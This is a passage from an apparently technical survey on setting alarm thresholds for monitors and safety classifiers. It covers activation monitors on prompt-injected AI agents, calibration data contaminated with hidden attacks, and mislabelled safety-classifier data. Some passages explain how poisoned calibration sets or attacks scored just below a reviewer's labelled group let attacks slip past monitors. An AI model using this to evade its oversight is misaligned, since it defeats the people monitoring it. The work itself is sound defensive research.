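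Repeated attempts also change how often users meet a false alarm. Suppose an agent may try a task ten times and each safe attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It is 5% if the alarms always occur together, and 50% if two never occur in the same task. An operator who knows only the rate per attempt can't tell which applies. Gao therefore gave each case the score of its highest-scoring safe attempt and set the threshold on the resulting 100 maxima. Alfano and colleagues counted false alarms per session for a similar reason.

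This method suits a system that retries tasks, and its results do not apply to one that makes a single attempt. Gao also recalibrated with one attempt per case, once for each of the ten random seeds. Only four of these ten calibrations had enough benign cases to support a threshold at a 5% budget.

### Good ranking, no detections

The activation monitors gave the following results on test data. A dash means that the policy abstained.

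| Setting | Independent benign examples for calibration | Threshold, 5% budget | False alarms | Detected | Threshold, 10% budget | False alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | highest score | 1.0% | 50.0% | 3rd highest | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 12th highest | 1.8% | 71.9% | 28th highest | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd highest | 0% | 5.3% | 5th highest | 18.7% | 52.6% |
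| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | none | – | – | none | – | – |

In the MUP row, the small sample leads to some lost detections even though the rule finds a threshold. The highest of 69 benign scores has an average false-positive rate of 1 in 70, or 1.4%, which leaves most of the 5% budget unused. The LASR test is flawed because 207 of its 969 requests also appear in the training data. On the 762 new requests, the monitor did about as well at the 5% budget, with a 70.7% detection rate and a 1.8% false-alarm rate.

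The AgentDojo results in the table are for the main monitor, which reads the activations at the last token of the agent's request. A second version, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual runs, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once.

An unsafe run that scores above 92% of the safe ones contributes to a high AUROC, but to trigger an alarm it has to beat the second highest of 100 scores, each of which is the maximum for its case. With no detections in 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, by the same formula as before, but even that rate would be of little use. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 such cases, but two more could not have made the monitor useful.

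### Fourteen false alarms in 75 cases

At the 10% budget, the main AgentDojo monitor had an upper bound of 8.9%. On test data, it flagged a safe attempt in 14 (18.7%) of the 75 cases that had one.

Bad luck could have made the calibration scores unusually low, which would put the threshold too low, or the test scores unusually high. Gao's calculation allows for both by drawing the true false-positive rate from Beta(5, 96) and then drawing the number of false alarms among 75 cases at that rate. The expected number is 3.7, and the chance of 14 or more is 0.17%. Gao examined three monitors at two budgets in the three settings with thresholds, so there were 18 chances for a surprise like this. Multiplying by 18, a crude but cautious correction, still gives only about 3%.

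Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions, although both came from one benchmark with the same agent and settings. The text monitor and the combined monitor did slightly worse, with 15 false alarms each, so the problem was not specific to activations.

The calculation treats the cases as independent, which is doubtful. Several AgentDojo cases can share a user task, and Gao kept all the cases from one task on the same side of the split. A few unusual tasks in the test set could therefore have produced a cluster of false alarms, which would make 14 less surprising. Even so, the rule's assumptions would be at fault, because 100 related cases provide less information than 100 independent ones.

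The number of attempts also mattered. When Gao repeated the analysis with only the first one, three or five attempts per case, the text and combined monitors had false-positive rates between 8.8% and 12.7%. These rates are much closer to the budget, but they come from fewer cases, and Gao ran this check after the main test.

### What more benign data can fix

More independent examples narrow the Beta distribution, so the operator can use a lower threshold and more of the budget. They also allow separate guarantees for different kinds of traffic. At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo text monitor flagged 2 of 75 benign cases, or 2.7%. Both were in the benchmark's Slack tasks, where the rate was 14.3%. A separate 5% guarantee for each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks would need at least 4 × 59 = 236 benign cases, but Gao had 100. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues warn that even a large dataset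 can become small once the operator divides it. Under the rule in *When accuracy hides risk*, the monitor cannot confirm anything if even one group is below the minimum size.

Extra calibration data cannot improve the monitor's scores. In LASR, the activation monitor detected 71.9% of refusals at the 5% budget, short of Gao's target of 80%. An ordinary quantile threshold, with no allowance for a finite sample, would have detected 74.8%. More calibration data could therefore recover only about three percentage points, because many refusals scored no higher than ordinary requests. At the 10% budget, sample size explained more of the gap. The ordinary threshold detected 81.3% of refusals, but with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%.

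*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) separates the limit set by sample size from the limit set by the model's own errors, for a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. With 59 candidate settings on its development data, the system needed 500 calibration events for an error budget of 10% and 2,000 for 5%. No sample size would have been enough for 1%, because the model's error rate was too high even at the lowest useful setting. With 885 candidates, the 5% budget needed 4,000 events, because each additional candidate is another chance for a setting to pass by luck.

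More data from the wrong source does not correct a mismatch between calibration and test data either. Yun and colleagues calibrated their image detector on 5,000 clean images, then tested it on benign images altered in five ways. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 5.22% of brightened images, 35.00% of images with added noise and 78.78% of pixelated images. Calibrating on a hundred times as many clean images would have produced almost the same threshold and the same false alarms. When they recomputed the threshold on images with the matching alteration, without changing the detector, the false-positive rates for all five alterations were between 4.50% and 5.36%.

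The new sample has to include every kind of input the detector will receive. In a related test across 12 combinations of dataset and model, Yun and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images at a time. Calibrating on noisy images alone led to false alarms on 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds together brought every rate to between 4.3% and 5.6%. An operator who calibrates on curated prompts and then receives real user traffic runs a similar risk of false alarms.

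Deng recommends considering recalibration whenever the detector, the equipment or the material changes, or when monitoring shows that benign scores have drifted. However, the higher threshold that lets pixelated images through after recalibration can also let more attacks through.

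## Attacks hidden in the reference data and a budget of 50 human labels

A strict limit on false alarms requires hundreds or thousands of benign examples, more than most operators can check by hand. Some of the records they assume are benign may therefore be attacks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out how this contamination shifts a threshold and how much of the damage a person can undo by labelling 50 records. They call the calibration set a reference set and the records that don't belong in it outliers, which include attacks, fraudulent payments and images of the wrong kind.

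### The conformal p-value

Bashari and colleagues turn each score into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the score is among the calibration scores. For a new input with score s and a calibration set of n scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

If 12 of 1,000 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. The detector flags the input when p ≤ α. With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 5%, at most 49 of them can be at least as high as the input's score, so that score must exceed the 50th-highest. The 50th-highest score is also the 951st-lowest, which is the threshold under the corrected quantile rule, so the two rules make the same decisions.

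The guarantee also carries over. If a benign input's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, the input has at most an α chance of getting a p-value of α or less. Operators can use this to test their calibration data, because the p-values of fresh benign inputs should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, treat a clear departure from this as evidence that exchangeability has failed. High-scoring attacks in the calibration set would cause a shortage of small p-values. However, the test needs verified benign inputs, and many of them if the budget is strict.

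### How hidden attacks raise the threshold

Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ benign inputs and n₁ outliers. Bashari and colleagues prove that

false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the threshold. If the detector works well, F is small, the bracket is positive and the false-positive rate falls below the budget.

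With 1,000 benign scores, a 5% budget and 20 hidden attacks that all score higher than any benign input, the threshold is the 51st-highest of 1,020 scores. The attacks occupy the first 20 places, so the threshold is the 31st-highest benign score instead of the 50th. A new benign input scores above it with probability 31/1,001, or 3.1%. The bound gives the same figure, because F is 0 and 0.05 − (20/1,001) × 0.95 = 0.031.

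With 60 hidden attacks, the threshold is the 53rd-highest of 1,060 scores, and the 53 highest scores all belong to attacks. The table extends the example. The values in its last column are calculated on the assumption that new attacks come from the same source as the hidden ones and also outscore every benign input.

| Hidden attacks | Threshold | Benign inputs flagged | New attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
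| 0 | 50th-highest benign score | 5.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 31st-highest benign score | 3.1% | 100% |
| 40 | 12th-highest benign score | 1.2% | 100% |
| 60 | 53rd-highest attack score | 0% | 87% |
| 100 | 55th-highest attack score | 0% | 54% |
| 200 | 60th-highest attack score | 0% | 30% |

The tipping point is the quantile rule's breakdown point, which is about equal to the budget. Here the 52nd hidden attack brings the attacks' share of the set to just under 5%, and from then on the threshold is an attack's score.

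If attacks make up a share ε of the calibration set and only a share α of all its scores can lie above the threshold, then at most α/ε of the attacks can lie above it. Even a perfect detector therefore misses attacks when ε exceeds α. It catches about the same share of new attacks from the same source. With 5% contamination and a 1% budget, the limit is 20%, however well the detector ranks its inputs.

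Real detectors score some attacks close to benign inputs, so they start missing attacks earlier. With 20 hidden attacks, any new attack scoring between the 50th-highest and the 31st-highest benign score now passes. In either case, the usual harm is missed attacks. An operator who looks only at false-alarm complaints would think the detector had improved.

### When contamination causes false alarms

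The effect reverses when F is greater than 1 − α, which at a 5% budget means that more than 95% of the hidden outliers score at or below the threshold. If a detector scores at random, 95% of the outliers fall in that range and contamination leaves its false-positive rate unchanged. For the effect to reverse, the detector has to do worse than chance near the threshold, like the perplexity filter that scored planted financial documents as more ordinary than clean ones. Someone could also deliberately choose foreign records that score low. These records enlarge the calibration set without adding high scores, so the threshold moves down among the benign scores.

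This reversed effect is weak. In the worst case F is 1, and the bound becomes α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). Sixty low-scoring records among 1,000 benign ones raise the false-positive rate from 5% to only 5.3%, and doubling it to 10% takes about as many foreign records as benign ones. By contrast, sixty high-scoring records are enough to raise the threshold into the range of attack scores. Contamination therefore hides attacks far more easily than it causes false alarms, at least while the benign records stay intact.

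A similar problem affects prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers that should contain the true answer at a chosen rate. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses how they behave when a small fraction of the calibration scores comes from another source. In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) simulated a case in which a fifth of the calibration points came from a source with very small errors. The score measured prediction error, so these points lowered the threshold. The intended failure rate was 10%, but 12.9% of clean test points fell outside their predicted ranges. The worst-case formula gives nearly the same rate, 0.10 × 1.25 = 12.5%.

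### Deleting the highest scores unseen

Since hidden attacks tend to score high, an operator might delete the highest calibration scores, a method Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim. This works if the deleted records are all attacks, but the highest scores in a real calibration set also include unusual benign inputs. Those inputs show how high benign scores can go, so deleting them lowers the threshold and causes false alarms.

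Suppose again that 20 attacks are hidden among 1,000 benign inputs, but the detector recognises only half of the attacks. Those ten alternate with ten benign inputs in the top 20 places, and the other ten attacks have ordinary scores. The table gives the resulting false-positive rates.

| Treatment of the calibration set | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | about 0.5% |
| Delete the 20 highest scores | 6.0% | 2.0% |
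| Label the 20 highest scores and remove only the attacks | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Blind deletion removes ten benign inputs from the top, which adds one percentage point to the false-positive rate at either budget. This is a modest overshoot at the 5% budget, but it doubles the number of false alarms at the 1% budget. The operator in this example guessed the number of attacks correctly. If the set had contained no attacks, deleting the 20 highest of 1,000 scores would have raised the rate to 6.9% at the 5% budget and to 2.9% at the 1% budget.

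Some designers accept this drawback. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a traffic system that drops the top 2% of its calibration scores before it looks for anomalies. The paper's bound on the false-positive rate is the nominal budget α plus the trimmed share plus the contaminated share. If both shares are 2%, the bound is 9% for a nominal budget of 5%, and 5% for a budget of 1%.

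Wang examines trimming with a separate filter score, which decides what to delete while the original score still sets the threshold. If the filter keeps a share p_c of the clean points and a share p_d of the foreign ones, the contaminated share after trimming is

ε p_d / ((1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d).

When p_c and p_d are equal, this is still ε, so the operator has thrown away data without making the rest any cleaner. The filter must also be no more likely to keep clean points with low detector scores than clean points with high ones. A filter that uses the detector's own score breaks this condition completely, because every clean point it deletes has a high score.

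In Wang's simulation, the foreign points lay far from the clean ones, so a filter that used only the inputs removed almost all of them, along with about 1% of the clean points. The failure rate fell from 12.9% to 10.5%, close to the 10.2% achieved with perfectly clean calibration data.

A test on United States census records had a different result. Wang took California as the clean population for a task of predicting employment, and mixed in records from Texas, New York and Florida. Three standard outlier filters each removed about 5% of the records in each group, so contamination was 20% before trimming and between 19.97% and 20.06% afterwards. The out-of-state records had done almost no harm even before trimming, so the test shows that the filters could not find them, but not how much harm such a failure would do when the contamination matters.

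An operator who cannot find the foreign records can instead assume a limit on their number. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), a method for spotting unusual periods in texts that people write over time, allows for up to b contaminated references among n. The denominator of its corrected p-value counts only n − b references, the smallest number that could be clean. This makes every p-value larger and protects the false-positive budget even if the foreign records score low. The correction can't restore lost detections, because larger p-values mean fewer flags. The operator also has to choose b without evidence. In an application to Amazon data, the paper treats b as an assumption to vary.

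### Two ways to spend 50 labels

If a person has time to label m records, the obvious plan is to draw m records at random, remove any outliers and calibrate on the rest. Bashari and colleagues call this Small-Clean. It leaves far fewer than the 99 benign scores that a 1% budget needs, so at that budget the detector never flags anything.

Their own method, Label-Trim, keeps the large calibration set and uses the labels where outliers are most likely to be:

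1. The detector scores all n calibration records and sorts them.
2. A person labels the m records with the highest scores.
3. The operator removes the records that the person has confirmed as outliers and keeps all the others, including the high-scoring benign ones.
4. The detector computes p-values against the records that remain.

Step 3 differs from blind deletion because it keeps all the benign scores, so the upper tail keeps its shape and the threshold does not fall too far. Outliers that the person never checked also stay in the set and can still raise the threshold.

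It is less obvious that the guarantee survives, because the labels cover only the top of the set, and the new input had no chance of being among the labelled records. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is at most

α + 1/(n₀ + 1) − (the remaining effect of the outliers still in the set),

provided that m ≤ α(n + 1). The last term has the same form as in the bound for untreated data, but it counts only the outliers that remain. The small extra term, 1/(n₀ + 1), allows for the new input's absence from the original ranking, where it could have displaced one record from the labelled group. With 1,000 benign records, it adds 0.1 percentage points.

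The condition on m means that the theorem covers a reviewer who works down from the highest score and stops by the time they reach the untreated threshold. About α(n + 1) calibration scores lie at or above that threshold, so the theorem allows 50 labels with 2,500 records and a 2% budget, but only 30 with 3,000 records and a 1% budget.

### Results on nine datasets

Bashari and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of tabular records (space-shuttle readings, credit-card payments and network connections) and six sets of images. In every image set, the benign inputs were photographs from CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from another collection, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or textures. The calibration sets held 2,500 tabular records or 3,000 images. Each result is an average over 100 random splits of the data, with a budget of 50 labels. Blind deletion removed as many records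 as there were outliers, a number that a real operator would not know.

The table gives the averages for the six image sets when 5% of the calibration data were outliers. Detection is relative to the untreated threshold at the same budget.

| Method | False positives, 1% budget | Relative detection | False positives, 3% budget | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.5% | 1.00 |
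| Blind deletion | 3.6% | 4.16 | 5.2% | 1.88 |
| Small random sample | 0% | 0 | 2.1% | 1.03 |
| Label-Trim | 0.8% | 1.79 | 2.1% | 1.22 |
| Perfect cleaning | 0.9% | 1.96 | 3.0% | 1.45 |

At the 1% budget, Label-Trim recovered about four fifths of the detection that perfect cleaning would have gained, even though 50 labels could remove at most a third of the 150 outliers in the calibration set. The threshold at this budget lies near the 30th-highest score, so cleaning the top 50 removes most of the distortion that affects it. At the 3% budget, the threshold lies near the 90th-highest score, below the 50 that the person checked, and Label-Trim recovered only about half of the gain.

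The relative figures start from a low base. At the 1% budget, the untreated threshold caught an average of 12% of outliers, ranging from 10% to 14% across image sets. This is consistent with the ceiling of 20% for a 1% budget and 5% contamination. Label-Trim raised the average to about 22%, and perfect cleaning raised it to 24%. Even then, the detector missed about three quarters of the outliers because it gave them scores that benign images also reached.

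Blind deletion caught about half of the outliers, but most of its large apparent gain in detection comes from exceeding the false-alarm budget. It flagged 3.6% of benign images on a budget of 1%, so roughly half or more of the 150 deleted images must have been benign. An operator who can tolerate that many false alarms could calibrate on clean data with a 3% budget and catch about 46% of the outliers.

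All the methods in the table use the same scores and differ only in where they put the threshold. The untreated threshold at a nominal budget of 2% flagged 0.9% of benign images and caught about 22% of outliers, almost the same result as Label-Trim at a budget of 1%. The 50 labels therefore brought the real false-positive rate close to the one the operator had asked for, but did not improve the detector itself. Without the labels, the operator could not have known that a nominal budget of 2% would flag only 0.9% of benign images.

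The main result at the 1% budget also falls outside the theorem, which allows 30 labels for 3,000 images rather than the 50 used. The false-positive rate still stayed within the budget. Bashari and colleagues saw the same thing on the shuttle data with up to 100 labels, and they attribute it to the outliers not having been designed to defeat the method. This is encouraging evidence for ordinary contamination, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker.

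The tabular results followed the same pattern. On the shuttle data, with 3% contamination and a 2% budget, 40 to 50 labels made Label-Trim nearly indistinguishable from perfect cleaning. Small random samples gave erratic results. On the network data, random samples of 55 or more labels even had a higher average detection rate than perfect cleaning. Bashari and colleagues attribute this to large swings in the false-positive rate between splits, with some thresholds far too low and others far too high.

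### Harder cases and remaining limits

Bashari and colleagues also raised the contamination to 15%, and Label-Trim still kept false positives within the budget. Its detection rate fell, partly because the training data contained the same share of outliers as the calibration data. Training the scoring model on more outliers makes it score them as less unusual, so fewer of them reach the top of the list that the person checks. Two weaker detectors had the same problem on the network data. Recalibrating with a cleaner set cannot fix this, because it doesn't change the scoring model.

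In another test, the researchers contaminated the data only with outliers that resembled benign inputs, such as shuttle outliers from the lower half of the outlier scores. Label-Trim again stayed within the budget and improved detection. However, the researchers selected these records from existing outliers rather than designing them to fool the detector. An attacker who knows the scoring model could aim for scores just below the labelled group, where a reviewer with 50 labels would never see the records. Enough of them would keep the threshold high. Protection against an attacker who can alter the calibration data at will requires a different kind of guarantee.

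A later change in the attacks is less of a problem for the false-positive budget, because the false-positive rate depends on benign inputs. Label-Trim's rate stayed under control when the test outliers gradually became harder to recognise than those in the calibration set. A change in the benign inputs would be more serious, because the theory assumes that the benign calibration records and future benign inputs are independent draws from one source. Bashari and colleagues leave other cases to future work.

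Bashari and colleagues also note that Label-Trim often remains too cautious when there are few labels, as in the results at the 3% budget, and that it needs someone to provide new labels on request. An operator may instead have a small clean set and a large contaminated one, and the researchers do not yet know how to use the first to clean the second safely.

Wang points out that an independent sample with clean labels can certify a threshold no matter how the operator chose it, but 50 labels are too few to confirm a 1% false-positive budget. Even if the detector flags none of 50 verified benign inputs, the operator can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below 5.8%.

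The labels in these experiments came with the datasets, so the simulated reviewer was always right. A human reviewer will see records that could be either attacks or unusual but harmless inputs. Bashari and colleagues advise treating doubtful records as benign and keeping them in the set, because this keeps the false-positive rate within its limit. But if a doubtful record is an attack, it stays near the top of the calibration scores and helps similar attacks pass.

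## Wrong labels in the data behind content-safety classifiers

The simulated reviewer in Bashari and colleagues' experiments never mislabelled a record, but real people often disagree about how to label the prompts used to build content-safety classifiers, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs for harmful requests. Designers often set these classifiers' thresholds from both harmful and benign examples, so mislabelling either kind can make a threshold wrong.

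### How often people dispute the labels

WildGuardMix is a public collection of prompts labelled harmful or safe. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 of its prompts without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

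These prompts were unusually hard. Ferrao and colleagues had trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and kept only prompts that the three gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so the disagreement rate for the whole collection is probably well below 27.5%. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which hide their purpose behind a story or a role, compared with 7.0% of the others.

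The students also disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55. If about half of their labels were "harmful", two students would have agreed on roughly 78% of prompts, not much more than the 72.5% agreement with the original labels. Much of the dispute is therefore about where harm begins, and a more careful labeller would not settle it. The new labels were still somewhat more useful. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels, and the students' labels raised its F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.)

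The technical report for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier from the company Astroware AI, gives a much higher rate of wrong labels for a different group of texts. Reviewers the report does not identify checked 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with the labels of English safety benchmarks. They decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier in 648, and left 41 open. They blamed the benchmark for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The prompts they reclassified as safe included a request for a joke about men and one for "a plan for world domination".

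HaloGuard's developers were assessing their own model by their own written policy. A joke about men may break one company's rules and not another's, so some of these "errors" are differences of policy. The review also covered only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed. If both labelled a harmful prompt safe, nobody checked it, so the corrections were almost certain to improve the model's results. The smaller version's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers call the corrected figures conservative because the reviewers did not reach every disagreement, but that does not make up for leaving the agreements unchecked.

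Both studies suggest that wrong labels are common among borderline texts, whose scores tend to lie near a threshold. Neither study gives an error rate that an operator could apply to another dataset.

### Two thresholds that use harmful examples

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three safety classifiers and set two thresholds for each, using 100 harmful and 100 benign texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for research on hate speech. The Youden threshold is the score at which the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is largest. The zero-miss threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so flagging everything at or above it catches all of them. The counts below follow from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

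| Classifier | Youden threshold | Harmful texts caught | Benign texts flagged | Zero-miss threshold | Harmful texts caught | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts costs 53 extra false flags.

Suppose someone mistakenly adds a benign text that scores 0.02 to BERT's harmful examples. The zero-miss threshold drops from 0.13 to 0.02. The classifier still flags the 59 benign texts it flagged before, and it now also flags any that score between 0.02 and 0.13. The rule takes the minimum of a sample, so its breakdown point is a single value, as it is for the maximum rules for image logits and perplexity.

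The Youden threshold barely moves. Of the 101 texts now labelled harmful, 86 score above 0.48, so the measured detection rate falls from 86% to 85.1%. The measured detection rate at every other threshold above 0.02 is also multiplied by 100/101, so the best threshold can change only if another was almost as good before. At 0.02, the detection rate is 100% but the false-positive rate is at least 59%. The difference between the two rates is therefore at most 41 points, compared with 79 points at 0.48.

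The Youden threshold can even survive a large number of wrong labels. Let ε be the share of texts labelled benign that are really harmful, and δ the share of texts labelled harmful that are really benign. If the mislabelled texts score like other texts of their true kind, the measured difference between the two rates is

(1 − ε − δ) × (the true difference)

at every threshold. Multiplying a curve by a positive constant does not move its peak, so with enough data the Youden threshold stays where it was. The peak does get flatter, and a small sample locates it less precisely. If half of the relabelled WildGuardMix prompts had originally been marked safe, and the students were always right, ε would be about 30% and δ about 25%. The curve would then keep only 45% of its height.

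The Youden rule is robust, but it ignores the operator's limit on false positives. It weights the two error rates equally even if benign texts are a thousand times more common than harmful ones. GPT-2's Youden threshold flags a quarter of the benign texts, which few operators of a public chatbot would accept.

Even with correct labels, the zero-miss threshold can miss harmful texts. A new harmful text from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100, so an operator should expect about 100 misses among 10,000 new ones. When Kezins and colleagues scored 10,000 harmful ToxiGen texts, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the zero-miss thresholds in the table. They treat these as real failures of the classifiers. The two examples they print contain openly bigoted statements, but one ends with a harmless reply, and a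 labeller who judged only that reply might have called the example benign. Resetting the threshold to the new minimum would make GPT-2's classifier flag nearly everything. An operator could instead accept a small miss rate and set the threshold at, say, the fifth-lowest of 100 harmful scores. One bad label could then move the threshold only to a neighbouring score.

### Wrong labels and the benign quantile

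The ordinary quantile rule uses only the scores of texts labelled benign. A harmful text wrongly labelled benign is therefore a hidden attack in the calibration set, and it usually raises the threshold, as in Bashari and colleagues' analysis.

A benign text labelled harmful drops out of the calibration set. This has little effect on the threshold if the labellers made such mistakes at random, because the remaining benign texts are still a fair sample. But labellers are more likely to misjudge a benign text that looks harmful, such as a violent joke, and a classifier probably gives it a high score too. Removing such texts lowers the threshold and raises false alarms, just as blindly deleting the highest scores would.

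| Threshold | Benign text labelled harmful | Harmful text labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of benign scores | Falls if the lost texts had high scores | Usually rises |
| Zero-miss | Falls to the text's score if that is the new minimum | Rises if the text had the lowest harmful score |
| Youden | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses held-out data to set a separate threshold for each category of harm, and favours detection in high-risk categories. The developers believe that public benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful. If the held-out data has the same fault, a threshold chosen to favour detection will be too low. Splitting the data by category also leaves fewer examples behind each threshold, so a few bad labels have more influence.

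### Correcting for a known error rate

An operator who knows how often the labels are wrong can estimate the true false-positive rate without finding a single wrong label. Each pile of labelled texts is a mixture. For a given threshold, let b be the share of truly benign texts that score above it and h the share of truly harmful ones. The operator can't observe b or h directly, but can measure B, the share of texts labelled benign that score above the threshold, and H, the same share for texts labelled harmful. If mislabelled texts score like others of their true kind, then

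B = (1 − ε)b + εh

H = (1 − δ)h + δb.

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them for b gives

b = [(1 − δ)B − εH] / (1 − ε − δ).

The operator computes b for each possible threshold and picks the lowest one at which b is within the budget.

Suppose that 4% of the texts labelled benign are harmful and 10% of those labelled harmful are benign. At some threshold, the true false-positive rate is 5% and the detection rate is 80%. The operator measures B, the share of texts labelled benign that are flagged, as 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 80% = 8%. Without a correction, the threshold seems to exceed a 5% false-positive budget, so the operator raises the threshold and loses detections. H, the share of texts labelled harmful that are flagged, is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%. The formula then gives the true false-positive rate, (0.9 × 8% − 0.04 × 72.5%) / 0.86 = 5%.

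The answer is sensitive to ε. If the operator uses the wrong value in the same example, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed share of harmful texts among those labelled benign | Estimated false-positive rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 4% (correct) | 5.0% | 5% |
| 6% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 10% | just below 0% | 5% |

Guessing too low a share of wrong labels leaves the threshold higher than it needs to be. An overestimate makes the false-positive rate look smaller than it is, so the operator lowers the threshold too far and exceeds the false-positive budget. The operator can tell that a guess is impossible if it produces a negative false-positive rate, but a guess of 6% does not produce one.

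With a strict false-positive budget, even a small error in ε matters. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is 60%, with the same label errors. The operator measures a false-positive rate of 3.4% among the texts labelled benign, and most of that comes from mislabelled harmful texts. Assuming an ε of 5% instead of 4% yields an estimate of 0.4%, less than half the true rate. Relabelling a random sample of 200 texts labelled benign would not estimate ε precisely enough. If eight turn out to be harmful, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%.

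Statisticians have built several methods on this idea. In 2021, Yao, Rava and colleagues adapted Neyman-Pearson classification, the approach behind Tong and colleagues' minimum sample sizes, to noisy labels. They found that methods that ignore the noise usually still keep the more serious error within its limit, but are so conservative that they lose detections. Their correction uses experts' lower bounds on the amount of noise. This is consistent with the table, because a guess that is too low makes the result more conservative.

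Other work concerns prediction sets, which should contain the true answer at a chosen rate. In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues showed that noise that makes the scores more variable tends to make these sets larger than necessary, so they still contain the true answer often enough. In *Adaptive Conformal Classification with Noisy Labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong calculated how far label noise shifts the actual rate from the chosen one and adjusted the threshold to compensate. In 2025, Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya proposed a way to use noisy labels to estimate the threshold that clean labels would give, when the noise follows a known pattern such as errors spread evenly over all classes.

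### When the errors depend on the text

The correction can fail even if ε and δ are exactly right. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, distinguish three kinds of label noise. The chance of an error may be the same for every example, depend only on the true class, or depend on the example itself. The two equations allow for the first two kinds but not the third.

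Ferrao and colleagues' results suggest that safety data has the third kind, since the students overturned more "safe" labels among adversarial prompts. A disguised request that fools a labeller may also fool the classifier and get a low score. In the example with a 5% budget, suppose only 30% of the mislabelled harmful texts score above the threshold, compared with 80% of the correctly labelled ones. B is then 6% instead of 8%, while H stays at 72.5%. Even with the correct values of ε and δ, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 2.9% when the true rate is still 5%, so an operator who trusts it will set the threshold too low.

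The equations also use the share of wrong labels within each pile, but researchers usually describe noise as the chance that a text of a given true class gets a given label. To convert between the two, you need the true proportion of harmful texts. If 5% of harmful texts get the label "benign", ε is about 5% in a dataset that is half harmful, but only about 0.05% in one that is 1% harmful. A value of ε measured on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a sample of ordinary traffic.

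### Wrong labels in the fitting set

A classifier's scoring model also learns from labels, and it can tolerate many random mistakes in them. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) corrupted some of the training labels for LeanGuard, a small safety classifier. Its average F1 score was 83.04 with the original labels, 82.16 with 10% corrupted and 80.56 with 30% corrupted. A second small model, based on T5, fell further, from 80.02 to 75.43.

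Arithmetic explains much of this resilience. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a clearly harmful text is labelled "harmful" 70% of the time, and a clearly benign text 30% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would output probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Harmful texts would still score above benign ones, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

However, a threshold carried over from a model with cleaner labels would fail badly. The model with noisy labels would never flag anything at 0.80, the threshold for Kezins and colleagues' Llama classifier. Recalibrating on correctly labelled benign texts would fix this, because the order of the scores has not changed.

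The F1 results are weak evidence of how label errors affect detection under a strict false-positive budget. With its original labels, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Na did not repeat that measurement with corrupted labels. That detection rate depends on the few highest-scoring benign texts, so it could change a lot while F1 barely changes. Na's random label flips are also easier to learn from than mistakes that follow a pattern. If labellers consistently mark one kind of disguised request as safe, the model learns to give it a low score, and changing the threshold will not separate it from benign texts.

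### Finding the wrong labels

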